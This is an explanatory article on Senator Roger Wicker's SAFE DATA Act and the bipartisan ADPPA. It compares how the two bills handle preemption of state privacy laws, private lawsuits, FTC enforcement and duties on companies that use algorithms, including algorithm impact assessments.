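# Roger Wicker on federal privacy law and algorithmic accountability: the SAFE DATA Act and the ADPPA

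## Why did Roger Wicker want one national privacy law, and what was in his 2020 bill?

Roger Wicker, a Republican senator from Mississippi, chaired the Senate Commerce Committee from 2019 to early 2021. After Democrats won control of the Senate, he was the committee's top Republican until the start of 2023. The committee oversees consumer protection, and much of the Senate's work on a general data privacy law went through it in those four years. Wicker proposed his own bill, the SAFE DATA Act, in 2020. In 2022 he and two House members, a Democrat and a Republican, released a compromise text, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA). Congress did not pass either bill.

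The United States regulates personal data one sector at a time, with separate federal statutes for medical records, credit reports, school records, bank customers, drivers' licence files and the data of young children online. No federal statute covers the rest, so a clothing shop or a search engine answers mainly to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices of any kind. California passed the California Consumer Privacy Act in 2018 to fill this gap. According to the law firm Orrick's *California AG, former FTC chairs argue about federal privacy law preemption* (2020), the act's main rights let residents find out what data a company has collected on them, ask the company to delete it, and opt out of its sale.

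Other states followed because Congress did not act, as the advocacy group EPIC told senators in *Protecting the Virtual You*. Twenty-two states had privacy laws by June 2026, according to Power 107's *Republican data privacy bill scrutinized in congressional hearing*. The software trade group BSA counted 10 Democratic and 11 Republican governors who had signed privacy laws with the same core structure.

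The parties in Congress could agree on much of what such a law should contain, but they split over preemption and the private right of action. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, named these as the two dividing lines when Wicker's bill came out. Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. A federal privacy law can set a floor that states may build on or a ceiling that replaces their laws. A private right of action lets individuals sue a company for breaking the law without waiting for a regulator. The two issues are harder to trade off than they look, because a federal law that replaces a state law also removes any right to sue that the state law contained.

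### Wicker's argument for one standard

Wicker set out his position at a hearing on 27 February 2019, soon after he became chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee. In his opening statement, included in the committee's *Wicker Convenes Hearing to Examine Consumer Data Privacy Issues*, he argued that data brings large benefits, but that criminals steal it and careless companies misuse it. He warned that if consumers stop trusting the internet marketplace, they will use it less and American innovation will suffer. He therefore wanted a national law with the same baseline rules online and offline, and he wanted the FTC to enforce it.

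Wicker wanted a national law to preempt state laws so that people would have the same protections throughout the country. He said a "national framework does not mean a weaker framework" than the laws already passed or under discussion in the states and abroad.

At a second hearing, on 4 December 2019, he added a business argument, speaking of clear and workable rules for companies in all 50 states. According to the transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Legislative Proposals to Protect Consumer Data Privacy* (2023), he also cited the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (a privacy law in force since 2018), California's act and near-daily reports of data breaches as reasons for Congress to legislate. When he introduced his bill in September 2020, he gave the pandemic as a further reason. More of life had moved online, he said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker, Thune,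 Fischer, Blackburn Introduce Consumer Data Privacy Legislation*, and "it is time to pass a uniform, national privacy law."

Wicker was in the minority by 2021. That July, he and other Republicans wrote to President Biden asking for "one national data protection standard, rather than a patchwork of state laws," as quoted in MediaPost's *Senators Wicker, Blackburn Push For Privacy Law That Would Override State Bills* (2021). In September, when the FTC was considering its own privacy rules, he objected that Congress, not the agency, had to write the law. Anything less, he argued in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Urges Congress to Pass Federal Data Privacy Legislation*, would leave businesses uncertain and consumers confused about how long their rights would last. David Vladeck, a former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, agreed at the hearing that Congress was the right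 body to decide. Wicker thus wanted the FTC to have more power to enforce rules but only limited power to make them.

A single national privacy law can be strict or lax. Wicker promised that his would not be weaker than state law, and whether he kept that promise depends on the text of his bill.

### From staff draft to Senate bill

That text began as a discussion draft, which committee staff publish for comment before anyone formally introduces a bill. Wicker's staff released it in November 2019 as the United States Consumer Data Privacy Act. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, introduced a rival bill the same month.

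On 17 September 2020 Wicker introduced the revised version, S. 4626, with Republican senators John Thune of South Dakota, Deb Fischer of Nebraska and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Much of the wording was unchanged, but the law firm Hunton (2020) identified several differences. The new version gave individuals a right to opt out before a company collects, processes or transfers their data, removed an exception for internal research to improve products, and gave the FTC new remedies. It also incorporated two separate proposals with Democratic supporters, one on ranking algorithms and the other on manipulative interface design. IAPP called it the strongest privacy bill that Senate Republicans had yet produced, and thought it might attract the largest bipartisan group so far.

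No Democrat signed on to the bill. Wicker held a hearing six days after introducing it. Drawing on press reports, the Free State Foundation's *Privacy Recap* (2020) noted that senators at the hearing focused on where they agreed, but preemption and private lawsuits remained the sticking points. The bill never left the committee, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2021.

### What individuals would have gained

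The U.S. Senate's *Setting an American Framework to Ensure Data Access, Transparency, and Accountability Act* (2020) would have regulated "covered data", information that identifies a person or device or can reasonably be linked to one. It excluded aggregated and de-identified data, public information, and data that an employer holds about workers and job applicants for employment purposes. Its duties would have applied to "covered entities", the companies and organisations that decide why and how to collect and use covered data. These would have included non-profits and telephone companies, which are largely outside the FTC's ordinary jurisdiction.

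Section 103 gives individuals four rights against a covered entity. They can see their data, along with the categories of outside companies that received it and the reasons for the transfer. They can have serious errors corrected. They can ask for deletion, though the company may remove identifying details instead. They can also get a machine-readable copy of the data they submitted, where technically feasible. The company has up to 90 days to respond and must answer two requests a year free of charge. It may refuse a request that would expose trade secrets or take disproportionate effort, among other grounds.

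Section 101 protects people who use these rights from losing service, but less fully than the sponsors' summary suggested. The ban on refusing service covers people who ask for access, correction or a copy, but not those who ask for deletion. The section also lets a company offer different prices and features to people who exercise their rights.

Section 104 of the bill required companies to get a person's clear consent before processing their sensitive data or passing it to a third party. Silence or continued use of a service would not count as consent. Sensitive data included health conditions, financial account numbers, fingerprints and face scans, private messages, and any location precise to within 1,750 feet. It also included persistent identifiers, such as the customer number in a cookie, which much of online advertising depends on. For all other data, companies only had to offer an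 opt-out.

Two other sections weaken these protections. Section 105 is headed "minimizing", and data minimisation ordinarily means that a company should collect no more data than it needs. The section permits whatever is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide or improve a product, but it also permits processing and transfers that are reasonably necessary for purposes described in the company's own privacy policy. The minimisation rule adds little, because the company writes the purposes used to judge its compliance. If a weather app's policy says that it shares users' locations with advertisers, the sharing has to be proportionate to advertising, but the app does not have to show that it needs to advertise in that way. It would still need consent for precise locations under section 104.

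Section 108 lists purposes for which companies may handle data despite nearly every other rule in that part of the bill, including the consent rule. Each use must be reasonably necessary, proportionate and limited to its purpose. The purposes include completing a purchase, stopping fraud, fixing a network and obeying a court order. Another is customer safety, for which the bill gives the example of authenticating people at the entrance to large public venues. A stadium could argue that this wording allows it to scan visitors' faces without asking them.

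The bill would have exempted small businesses from sections 103 and 105. To qualify, a company had to average no more than $50 million in annual revenue over three years, process the data of fewer than a million people a year, never employ more than 500 people at once, and earn less than half its revenue from transferring data. Customers of an exempt company would have had no federal right to see or delete their data, although the consent rule for sensitive data would still have applied.

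### Who could enforce the bill

Only public officials could enforce the bill, which contains no private right of action. Under section 401, the FTC would treat a violation as a breach of one of its own rules against unfair or deceptive practices, which opens a company to civil penalties. The penalties would go into a fund to compensate the people affected. Section 402 would let state attorneys general sue in federal court for injunctions, damages and penalties on behalf of their residents. They would have to notify the FTC first where feasible, and could not sue a company over the same violations while an FTC case against it was under way.

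Section 403 dealt with the FTC's power to recover money, which the sponsors said they were restoring at the agency's request. The FTC Act allows the agency to ask a court to stop a company that is breaking the law or is about to. Wicker's bill would have extended this to companies that had already stopped, and let the court order refunds, restitution and the surrender of unjust gains, going back ten years. The change would have applied to every law the FTC enforces, not only privacy law.

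The bill authorised $100 million for the FTC's new work. An authorisation only permits Congress to appropriate money later, though some contemporary summaries treated the sum as already provided. The bill also barred the FTC from using its general power over unfair and deceptive practices in privacy cases unless the action was consistent with the new act.

Section 404 would also have treated a company as complying with the act if it met a voluntary standard drawn up outside government and approved by the FTC. The FTC could approve a standard only if it protected people at least as well as the relevant parts of the act and included independent assessments. A company that claimed to meet a standard but did not would be liable for an unfair or deceptive practice. The provision's effect would depend on how strict the approved standards were and who checked compliance.

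### What section 405 would have done to state law

Section 405(a) says no state or local government may "adopt, maintain, enforce, or continue in effect" any law or rule "related to the data privacy or data security" of covered entities, or to their activities in connection with either. This covers both existing and future laws. The words "related to" matter more, because they displace any state law about data privacy or security that applies to a covered entity, even where the federal act has no rule on the point. A narrower clause might displace only state laws that contradict the federal act or regulate the same conduct.

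The bill overrode state privacy laws, except those that require companies to notify consumers of a data breach. It also generally overrode other federal privacy rules, but it preserved 11 named statutes, including those on health records, credit reports and children's online data, and exempted activities already subject to them.

The bill would have overridden California's Consumer Privacy Act. Residents would have kept much of that act's substance, including access, deletion and an opt-out, and gained a right to correct errors and the consent rule for sensitive data. The state's attorney general could still have brought privacy cases, but under the federal act and in federal court. Residents would have lost their right under California's act to sue after certain data breaches, because the bill's exception for state breach laws covered only the duty to notify. The state legislature could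 not have strengthened the rules later, even in response to new practices.

Illinois stood to lose more, because its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans, and it allows people to sue companies that do not. Wicker's bill also required consent for biometric data, but it made exceptions in section 108 and did not let people sue. On a plain reading, workers whose employer makes them clock in by fingerprint would have had neither protection. The bill would have preempted the Illinois law, because that law relates to the data privacy of a covered entity, and the federal consent rule would not have applied, because the bill excluded employee data. Customers of small businesses would also have had no federal right of access or deletion, and no prospect of getting one from their state.

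### Objections and replies

The digital rights group Access Now criticised the bill within days. In *The SAFE DATA Act is "safe" in name only* (2020), it objected that the bill relied on transparency and consent and so added little to existing law. It also objected that the bill had no civil rights protections, that its minimisation section did not require minimisation, and that it gave the FTC no significant increase in authority or funding. The bill would also override the California and Illinois acts and Maine's broadband privacy law, though parts of it were weaker than those laws.

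Some of these criticisms are better founded than others. The complaint about data minimisation fits the text of section 105 closely. The complaint about the FTC goes too far, because the bill did add the power to recover money, authority over non-profits and telephone companies, and new civil penalties, even if the funding was only a promise. Access Now was right about civil rights in the 2020 bill, which required the FTC to pass evidence of discrimination to other agencies and to study the matter, but did not itself forbid discrimination.

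The wider argument was over whether federal law should stop states from setting stricter privacy rules. At Wicker's hearing on 23 September 2020, California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, asked the committee for "a federal privacy-protection floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could tailor protections to their own residents and keep up with new technology. Two former heads of the FTC, Jon Leibowitz and Maureen Ohlhausen, replied that one national standard could serve consumers better than the state laws it replaced, as long as Congress made it strong. Both were linked to the 21st Century Privacy Coalition, which Access Now described as industry-backed. Leibowitz wanted the standard to include penalties for first offences and let the FTC get money back for consumers. The bill went a long way towards both. A third former chairman, William Kovacic, proposed a network in which federal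 and state regulators would work together on policy.

Business groups backed Wicker. In its *C_TEC Statement Applauding Introduction of the SAFE DATA Act* (2021), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce agreed with him that Congress should write privacy rules, not federal agencies or states. Morgan Reed, who heads a trade association for app developers, told the committee in September 2021 that preemption was the key to small businesses' success. A small developer with customers in every state can fairly complain about having to meet many different sets of rules, but a high federal standard would solve that problem as well as a low one.

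Wicker told the same hearing that private lawsuits often hinder innovation and end up "benefiting trial lawyers rather than consumers." Ohlhausen agreed that broad rights to sue under other statutes had burdened small firms without serving consumers. Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist of the FTC, disagreed, saying that regulators lack the capacity to enforce such a law alone and that private suits make up the difference. Wicker's bill would not have allowed private lawsuits, which can be wasteful but can also be the only remedy a person has when an agency is too busy to take the case.

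Wicker reintroduced the SAFE DATA Act as S. 2499 on 28 July 2021, with Blackburn as the only co-sponsor. The U.S. Senate's *Setting an American Framework to Ensure Data Access, Transparency, and Accountability Act* (2021) kept the preemption sentence word for word. It dropped the section on the FTC's power to recover money and the two proposals on algorithms and interface design that Thune and Fischer had supported. A new clause partly answered Access Now's civil rights objection by barring companies from using covered data in violation of federal civil rights laws. Such conduct was already illegal, but the clause would have made it a privacy violation too, which the FTC could pursue. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day Wicker introduced it, and ProPublica's *S.2499* (2021) lists no major action after that.

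## What did the 2022 draft change on state laws and private lawsuits?

On 3 June 2022 Wicker released a discussion draft of the ADPPA with Democrat Frank Pallone of New Jersey and Republican Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington. Pallone chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and McMorris Rodgers was its senior Republican. The committee's *House and Senate Leaders Release Bipartisan Discussion Draft* (2022) called it the first comprehensive privacy proposal with support from both parties and both chambers. In a joint statement, the three described it as "the best opportunity to pass a federal data privacy law in decades."

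Earlier attempts at a joint text had stalled on preemption of state laws and private lawsuits. According to Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Unveil Landmark Bipartisan Privacy Proposal*, House committee staff from both parties had released a draft that left both issues in brackets, with no wording on either. The 2022 draft included wording on both, but Maria Cantwell, who by then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, did not back it.

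### The bill's path through the House

A House subcommittee held a hearing on 14 June. On 21 June Pallone and Rodgers introduced the bill as H.R. 8152, together with Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat, and Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican. The subcommittee approved it two days later at a markup, a meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on whether to advance it. On 20 July the full committee adopted a revised text and approved it by 53 votes to 2. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Roll Call Vote #137* (2022) shows that every Republican who voted supported it. Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, both California Democrats, voted against it.

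The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) records that the committee formally reported the bill on 30 December 2022 and that it went onto the Union Calendar, a list of bills ready for the full House. Some later articles wrongly say that the bill never left committee. That Congress had only days left, and the bill lapsed in January 2023 without a House vote.

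### What each party gave up

In the ADPPA, Democrats accepted general preemption of state privacy laws, and Republicans accepted a limited private right of action. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) compared several bills that each party had written alone. A November 2021 draft by House Republicans overrode state privacy laws and allowed no private lawsuits. Cantwell's bill allowed private lawsuits and overrode only state laws that gave people less protection.

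Wicker's 2020 bill had matched the Republican position on both points. Less than two years later, he backed a bill that allowed private lawsuits and preserved a long list of state laws. His own bill had preserved only state laws on breach notices. He kept his central position that states could not keep or pass general privacy laws of their own.

### Which state laws would have survived

In the text that the committee approved, printed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), the preemption clause (section 404(b)) would have stopped states from adopting, keeping or enforcing any law "covered by the provisions of this Act". That is narrower than "related to", the phrase in Wicker's 2020 bill, because a state rule on a subject that the federal act doesn't address has a better chance of surviving. The difference might have been small in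 practice, because the ADPPA would have regulated nearly every step in collecting, using and sharing personal data, leaving few state privacy rules outside it. The Congressional Research Service expected it to override the general privacy laws of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Utah and Virginia, the five states that had them at the time.

The list of exceptions matters more than the wording of the rule. It has 19 entries, and many of them protect laws that nobody thinks of as privacy codes, such as criminal law, contract law, civil rights law and statutes against fraud or stalking. Others protect real privacy rules:

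- state laws on the privacy of employees and students;
- laws on data breach notices;
- provisions on facial recognition, wiretapping and electronic surveillance;
- provisions on medical, financial and library records;
- two Illinois statutes, on biometric and genetic information;
- section 1798.150 of the California Civil Code, which lets people sue after certain data breaches.

For some people, the 2022 draft would have reversed the effect of the 2020 bill. Illinois workers who clock in by fingerprint, for example, could still have sued under the state's biometric law. Californians would have kept their right to sue over data breaches but lost most of the rest of their state's privacy act.

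General consumer protection laws survive too, but a plaintiff cannot use a violation of the ADPPA as an element of a claim under them. Otherwise, a plaintiff could have sued immediately under a state's unfair practices statute and avoided the ADPPA's limits on private suits.

Section 404(c) preserves state common law and "any statute creating a remedy for civil relief". Read literally, this might save any state privacy law that lets people sue, including laws that section 404(b) is meant to displace. The committee's report restates section 404(c) without explaining how it fits with section 404(b), so judges would have had to resolve the conflict.

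### How a person could sue

Section 403 sets out the private right of action. The June draft made people wait four years after the act took effect before they could sue, and the sponsors cut this to two years in the bill reported in July. Because the act would have taken effect 180 days after enactment, private suits could have begun about two and a half years after it became law.

Only some breaches of the act can lead to a private suit. People can sue over the rules on sensitive data, their rights to see, correct and delete data, retaliation for using those rights, discrimination and poor data security. They cannot sue over section 101, the general rule that a company must collect no more data than it needs. This is a large omission because the sponsors presented data minimisation as one of the bill's main protections. People can, however, sue over a separate minimisation rule for sensitive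 data. A company is exempt from private suits if it has less than $25 million in annual revenue, handles the data of fewer than 50,000 people and earns less than half its revenue from transferring data.

Suppose an adult in Ohio learns that a fertility app, without asking her, told an advertising firm she was pregnant. Health information is sensitive data, and section 102 generally bars companies from sharing it with third parties without express consent. The app's owner takes in $60 million a year, too much to qualify for the small-company exemption. Once the waiting period is over, she would take these steps.

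1. She writes to the FTC and to Ohio's attorney general to say that she intends to sue. They have 60 days to tell her whether they will intervene in the case.
2. Her lawyer holds back any demand for money until those 60 days are up, because the bill treats an earlier demand as unlawful and in bad faith. The eventual letter has to include a link to the FTC's page on people's rights under the act. If the letter lacks the link, a court may dismiss the case until the lawyer corrects the omission.
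3. If she wants a court order to stop the sharing, she gives the company 45 days' written notice of the provisions it has broken. The company can defeat this part of her claim if it shows the court that it has fixed the problem and promises in writing not to repeat it.
4. She files in federal court. If she wins, the court can award compensation for her losses, an order against the company, a declaration of her rights, and reasonable legal fees.

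Curing the violation would not end her claim for compensation. The 45-day notice applies to damages claims only when the defendant is a small or medium-sized business, defined partly as having average revenue of $41 million or less. But she would still have to prove a loss, and it is hard to put a dollar value on an advertiser's knowledge of a pregnancy. The bill sets no minimum award. The award of legal fees helps, since a lawyer might otherwise refuse a claim worth a few hundred dollars.

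Her largest obstacle may be the app's terms of service. Many companies require customers to agree in advance to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and to give up the right to join a class action. The ADPPA cancels both terms for people under 18, so a 17-year-old with the same complaint could go to court and join a class action. For adults, it cancels only the arbitration term, and only when the claim concerns physical harm or gender or partner-based violence. If the Ohio woman had accepted such terms, she would probably have to bring her case alone before an arbitrator.

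Some critics thought these limits were too strict, while others thought they were too loose. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a digital rights group that welcomed the draft overall, wrote to the House committee that "few cases would ever meet its onerous requirements." Daniel Castro of ITIF, a technology policy think tank, thought the draft still allowed too many private suits. In *Review of the Proposed “American Data Privacy and Protection Act,” Part 1*, Castro (2022) pointed out that the June version blocked a private suit if the FTC or a state attorney general decided to bring its own. He argued that the remaining cases would be the ones no agency wanted, and so would probably lack merit.

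That inference is weak. An agency may pass over a good case because it lacks staff, a problem Ashkan Soltani had raised in the Senate. The reported bill also let the agencies join a private suit but no longer let them block one, so the premise no longer applied. The Center for Democracy & Technology's complaint is stronger, because the July changes shortened the wait but left most adults bound by arbitration terms. Wicker gave up his opposition to private lawsuits in principle, but the suits he accepted would have been slow to start and, for many adults, hard to bring before a judge.

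### California's objection

California had the most to lose from preemption. Mahoney (2022), in *Analysis and Recommended Agency Position on Federal Legislation, H.R. 8152*, told the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's privacy act, that the bill would preempt nearly all of the act's provisions. The board voted unanimously on 28 July to oppose the bill. In its letter to House leaders, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022) objected that the bill would replace the state's protections with weaker ones. California's attorney general and nine other attorneys general also wrote to Congress, asking for a federal law that set minimum protections and let states go further.

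Eshoo had already tried to make the bill a minimum standard that states could exceed. Her amendment at the July markup, *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (Eshoo, 2022), would have changed the heading "Preemption" to "Preservation" and let a state law stand unless it was inconsistent with the federal act. A law that protected consumers better would not have counted as inconsistent. The committee rejected the amendment 48 to 8. In a statement reproduced in Fox Rothschild's *Congresswoman Says No to ADPPA Citing Preemption of California Law* (2022), Eshoo argued that states need room to "respond to changes in technology and expand rights where necessary." The Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade* a month earlier, and she also feared that police could use the bill's exceptions to obtain data about abortions.

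Soltani, by then the head of California's privacy agency, told the Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California’s tougher protections* (2022) that Californians would lose two protections the federal bill didn't offer. One was the right to opt out of automated profiling. The other was the right to delete or block the sale of inferences about them, such as a guess from location data that someone had visited an abortion clinic. He had a good case on profiling, because the bill's opt-outs covered data transfers and targeted advertising but not profiling in general. His point about inferences is doubtful, because the reported bill's definition of covered data "may include derived data", which the bill defines to include inferences about a person, and people could ask a company to delete covered data or stop its transfer.

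As part of their response to California, the sponsors let the state's privacy agency enforce the federal act in the July text. Byte Back (2022), a law blog, described this change as an attempt to ease the criticism. The agency would have kept its staff and enforcement role, but it could not have enforced most of the state act it was created to enforce. The Los Angeles Times reported doubts about whether Congress can give a state agency this power.

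Pallone would not agree to make the federal law a floor that states could exceed. He told the committee that Eshoo's amendment would undo the bill's compromises and could lose Republican support. The terms of the bargain support his view, because her amendment would have kept the private right of action while removing most of what Republicans had received in exchange for it.

The ADPPA would have given new rights to residents of the 45 states that had no general privacy law in 2022. Even Eshoo saw the bill as an improvement for much of the country, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Positive and Negative Responses to Committee's Action*. But Californians would have given up some existing rights and, more importantly, their legislature's power to add others. Congress had failed for years to pass a national privacy law, so California had reason to doubt that Congress would keep one up to date.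 For 48 public interest groups, the same history was a reason to accept the compromise. In an August letter, they urged the House to do so because another failure might delay any progress for years.

Five other California Democrats voted for the bill in committee, but one of them, Doris Matsui, said she would not support it on the floor without changes. The decisive intervention came from House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also a California Democrat, who had great influence over which bills reached the floor. On 1 September she praised the committee's work and credited Democrats with winning consumers the right to seek damages in court (ACA International, 2022). But she also called it "imperative that California continues offering and enforcing the nation's strongest privacy rights" (Orrick, *Pelosi cites preemption concerns in federal privacy bill*, 2022). She did not reject the bill outright and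 promised to work with Pallone on California's concerns, but they had not agreed on a text when that Congress ended.

### ITIF's objection to the exceptions

ITIF objected that the bill displaced too little state law, the opposite of California's complaint. Castro argued three days after the draft's release that a long list of exceptions defeats the purpose of preemption, which is to reduce companies' costs by giving them one set of rules. He singled out breach notices, on which every state already had its own law. He also thought it unfair to spare laws in Illinois and California but not those in Virginia, Utah, Colorado and Connecticut, writing that this "reeks of backroom dealing."

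ITIF nevertheless preferred the compromise to no law. When Pelosi objected in September, ITIF replied in *No State Should Stand in the Way of Privacy Protections* (2022) that the bill was "far from perfect" but important. It warned that a patchwork of state laws could cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years. The House committee's report used the same estimate, which assumes that every state passes a comprehensive law, though only five had done so by then.

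By July 2026, ITIF preferred another bill, the SECURE Data Act, which would override state privacy laws in full and allow no private suits. ITIF's *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* repeated that the ADPPA's exceptions "fundamentally undermine the purpose of preemption." It also gave the ADPPA's period for curing violations as 180 days, but the reported bill allows 45 days in private suits.

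The objection is strongest for the exceptions on facial recognition, health information and biometric data. A company that scans faces in several states would still have had to check each state's rules, and in Illinois it would have faced lawsuits under both state and federal law. The objection is weaker for the list of exceptions as a whole, because keeping state criminal law or contract law does not give a company a second set of privacy rules to follow. On breach notices, ITIF asked for more than Wicker had sought in 2020.

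## What would the two bills have required of companies that use algorithms?

Wicker's 2020 bill, the SAFE DATA Act, would have required the FTC to study whether algorithms discriminate. It would also have let people switch off personalised ranking on most websites. The ADPPA would have banned discriminatory uses of personal data and required large companies to report every year on the harms their algorithms might cause.

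### Algorithms in the SAFE DATA Act

The U.S. Senate text of the 2020 bill defines an algorithm as a process based on machine learning, statistics or similar techniques that uses covered data to make a decision or help a person make one. Section 201, which covers algorithms that discriminate, would have placed duties only on the FTC and would not have required companies to test or change their algorithms. If the FTC obtained evidence that a company's use of data may have broken federal anti-discrimination law, it would have had to send the evidence, minus any trade secrets, to a federal or state agency with the power to act. It would also have had to study discrimination by algorithms, publish a report within three years and write guidance for companies.

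Section 205 covered "opaque algorithms", which choose or order what a user sees online based on personal data that the user did not expressly provide for that purpose. An example is a social media feed that ranks posts by what the company has inferred about the user. A feed that only shows posts from accounts the user follows is not opaque, because the user chose those accounts. Search terms, saved preferences and current location also count as expressly provided, but browsing history does not, and neither do inferences about the user, even if the company draws them from data the user supplied.

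A platform with an opaque algorithm would have had to tell users about it, in a notice they could dismiss, and offer a version of the platform without it, with a prominent icon for switching between the two. The platform could have kept the personalised version as the default, so the requirement would mainly have helped people who noticed the icon and chose to use it. Small platforms would have been exempt, under size limits much like those in the bill's small-business exemption.

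Section 206 applied only to online services with more than 100 million authenticated users in a 30-day period. It barred them from designing interfaces that undermine people's choices in order to get their consent or data, and from using features that encourage compulsive use by children under 13, such as videos that play automatically. These companies would have needed each user's informed consent before sorting users into groups for behavioural experiments, and agreement to general terms of service would not have counted. Each experiment would also have needed approval from an independent review board that the company had to set up and register with the FTC. However, the companies could form a standards body registered with the FTC, and the FTC could not bring a case under section 206 against a company that had relied on the body's guidance in good faith.

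Section 107 of the 2020 bill, its closest provision to an algorithm review, required privacy impact assessments from large data holders. These were companies that in the past year had handled the data of more than 8 million people, or the sensitive data of more than 300,000. They would have had to weigh the benefits of their riskier data practices against the possible harm to privacy, and review those practices again at least every two years. They would not have had to assess whether their algorithms treated people fairly. The company's privacy officer would have approved the assessment, and section 107 did not require the company to publish it or send it to the FTC.

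### The ADPPA's ban on discrimination

The ADPPA did not require companies to let users switch off opaque algorithms. Its definition of consent used almost the same words about manipulative interfaces as section 206 of the SAFE DATA Act, but applied them to every covered entity instead of only the largest services. Most of the ADPPA's rules on algorithms were in its section 207.

Section 207(a) of the bill reported by the House Committee on Energy and Commerce bars companies from using covered data in a way that discriminates in goods or services, or denies people equal enjoyment of them, on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex or disability. The ban applies to companies of any size and to service providers, which process data on another organisation's behalf. It does not apply to private clubs, to a company's tests of its own systems for unlawful discrimination, or to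 efforts to diversify a pool of applicants, participants or customers. The committee argued in its report that existing federal law does not cover every discriminatory use of personal data in the sale of goods and services.

The ban does not mention intent, which matters for algorithms because they can treat racial groups differently without anyone meaning them to. A machine-learning system may never receive anyone's race as an input, but postcodes or shopping habits can stand in for it. Lawyers call it disparate impact when a rule that looks neutral falls more heavily on one group. Section 207(c) lists disparate impact among the harms that companies must address, but the ban itself, in section 207(a), doesn't mention it, so a defendant could argue that Congress left it out on purpose. The other side would have a good reply, because the ban covers conduct that "otherwise makes unavailable"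 equal enjoyment of goods or services, and in 2015 the Supreme Court relied on very similar words when it held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact.

The definition of covered data excludes information that an employer collects from job applicants and uses only for hiring, which leaves a gap in both the ban and the assessments. On a plain reading, section 207 would have covered a website's targeting of job advertisements, but not the employer's software for ranking applicants.

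### Assessments and design evaluations

Section 207(c) would have applied to a "covered algorithm", a process that makes decisions about covered data, or helps a person make them, using machine learning, natural language processing, other artificial intelligence techniques or something of similar or greater complexity. This would have covered software that scores loan applications. It would also have covered most social media feeds, because the definition expressly includes systems that rank, recommend or promote information.

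A large data holder would have had to carry out an algorithm impact assessment if it used a covered algorithm in a way that "poses a consequential risk of harm" to people. The first was due within two years of enactment, and a new one every year after that. Each assessment had to contain:

- a detailed description of how the company designed the algorithm, with its purpose and proposed uses;
- a detailed description of the data it uses, including any training data;
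- a description of its outputs;
- a judgement on whether the algorithm is necessary and proportionate to its purpose;
- the steps the company has taken, or will take, to reduce potential harms.

The harms that these steps must address include harms to people under 17 and disparate impact by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, disability or political party registration. They also include harms from algorithms that advertise or control access to housing, education, employment, healthcare, insurance or credit, or that control access to public accommodations such as hotels and restaurants. The ban in section 207(a) does not mention party registration, so a company would have had to report on what it was doing about political bias that the section did not prohibit.

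The algorithm design evaluation would have come earlier. Any covered entity or service provider that knowingly developed a covered algorithm to further a "consequential decision" would have had to examine the algorithm's design, structure and inputs, including training data, before putting it to use, to reduce the risk of the same harms. This duty had no size threshold, so it would have applied even to a ten-person start-up building credit-scoring software. The bill did not define "consequential decision" or "consequential risk", although both duties depended on these phrases. The FTC would have had to publish guidance, but its deadline was also two years after enactment, so companies might have had to finish their first assessments before the guidance came out.

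Companies would have had to send each assessment or evaluation to the FTC within 30 days of completing it, and give it to Congress on request. They could have chosen to publish a summary, and could have left out trade secrets and other confidential information. Section 207 would not have required the FTC to approve an algorithm before a company used it. The FTC could have used information it learned only from these submissions to enforce the ADPPA and existing consent orders, and to report to Congress on good practice, but not to enforce other laws.

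### What changed after the June draft

The sponsors narrowed these duties between the June draft and the reported bill. According to ITIF's *Review of the Proposed “American Data Privacy and Protection Act,” Part 2* (2022), the draft required yearly assessments from large data holders "that use algorithms", regardless of the algorithm's risk. The law firm Mayer Brown (2022) quoted an apparently intermediate version, which covered algorithms that "may cause potential harm to an individual". The reported bill covers only algorithms that pose a consequential risk, and lets the FTC exempt those with low or minimal risk. In the version Mayer Brown described, the design evaluation covered algorithms that handle covered data or publicly available information for any purpose. The reported bill limits it to algorithms that process covered data for consequential decisions.

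The definition of a large data holder also changed. ITIF described the draft's threshold as sensitive data on 100,000 people or other data on 5 million. Under the reported bill, a company has to meet three tests in the same year: at least $250 million in revenue, data on more than 5 million people or devices, and sensitive data on more than 200,000. The SAFE DATA Act's data thresholds were higher, but a company needed to meet only one of them, and revenue did not matter.

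An amendment at markup made the assessments more demanding. The National Law Review reported that it added the two-year deadline, the statement of purpose, the detailed description of data and the judgement on necessity and proportionality. But the sponsors removed a provision for outside auditors or researchers to carry out the assessments, so companies could assess themselves. The reported bill also applied the requirements to fewer companies.

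### A housing website under both bills

A hypothetical apartment-listing website has 10 million users, all in the United States, and $400 million in annual revenue. It uses a machine-learning model trained on past clicks to decide which users see which housing advertisements. Nobody programmed the model to use race, but it learns to show apartments in wealthier districts mainly to white users.

Under the SAFE DATA Act, older civil rights laws would decide whether this was illegal. The FTC would pass any evidence it came across to an agency such as the Department of Housing and Urban Development, which enforces the Fair Housing Act. The website is too small for section 206, but section 205 probably applies, because the bill's definition of a ranking system includes any "method of automated content selection". The company would have to post a notice and offer a version that ignores users' browsing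 histories and its inferences about them. Switching to that version would change only what that user saw. With more than 8 million users, the company would also have to complete a privacy impact assessment, but it could do so without comparing the advertisements that Black and white users see.

The ADPPA would apply directly to the discrimination. The website could be liable under section 207(a), at least if courts read the ban to cover disparate impact. Before launch, its engineers would have to check whether using the click data could steer housing advertisements by race. The bill lists housing advertisements among the harms to address, so the company would have difficulty arguing that choosing who sees an advertisement is not a "consequential decision".

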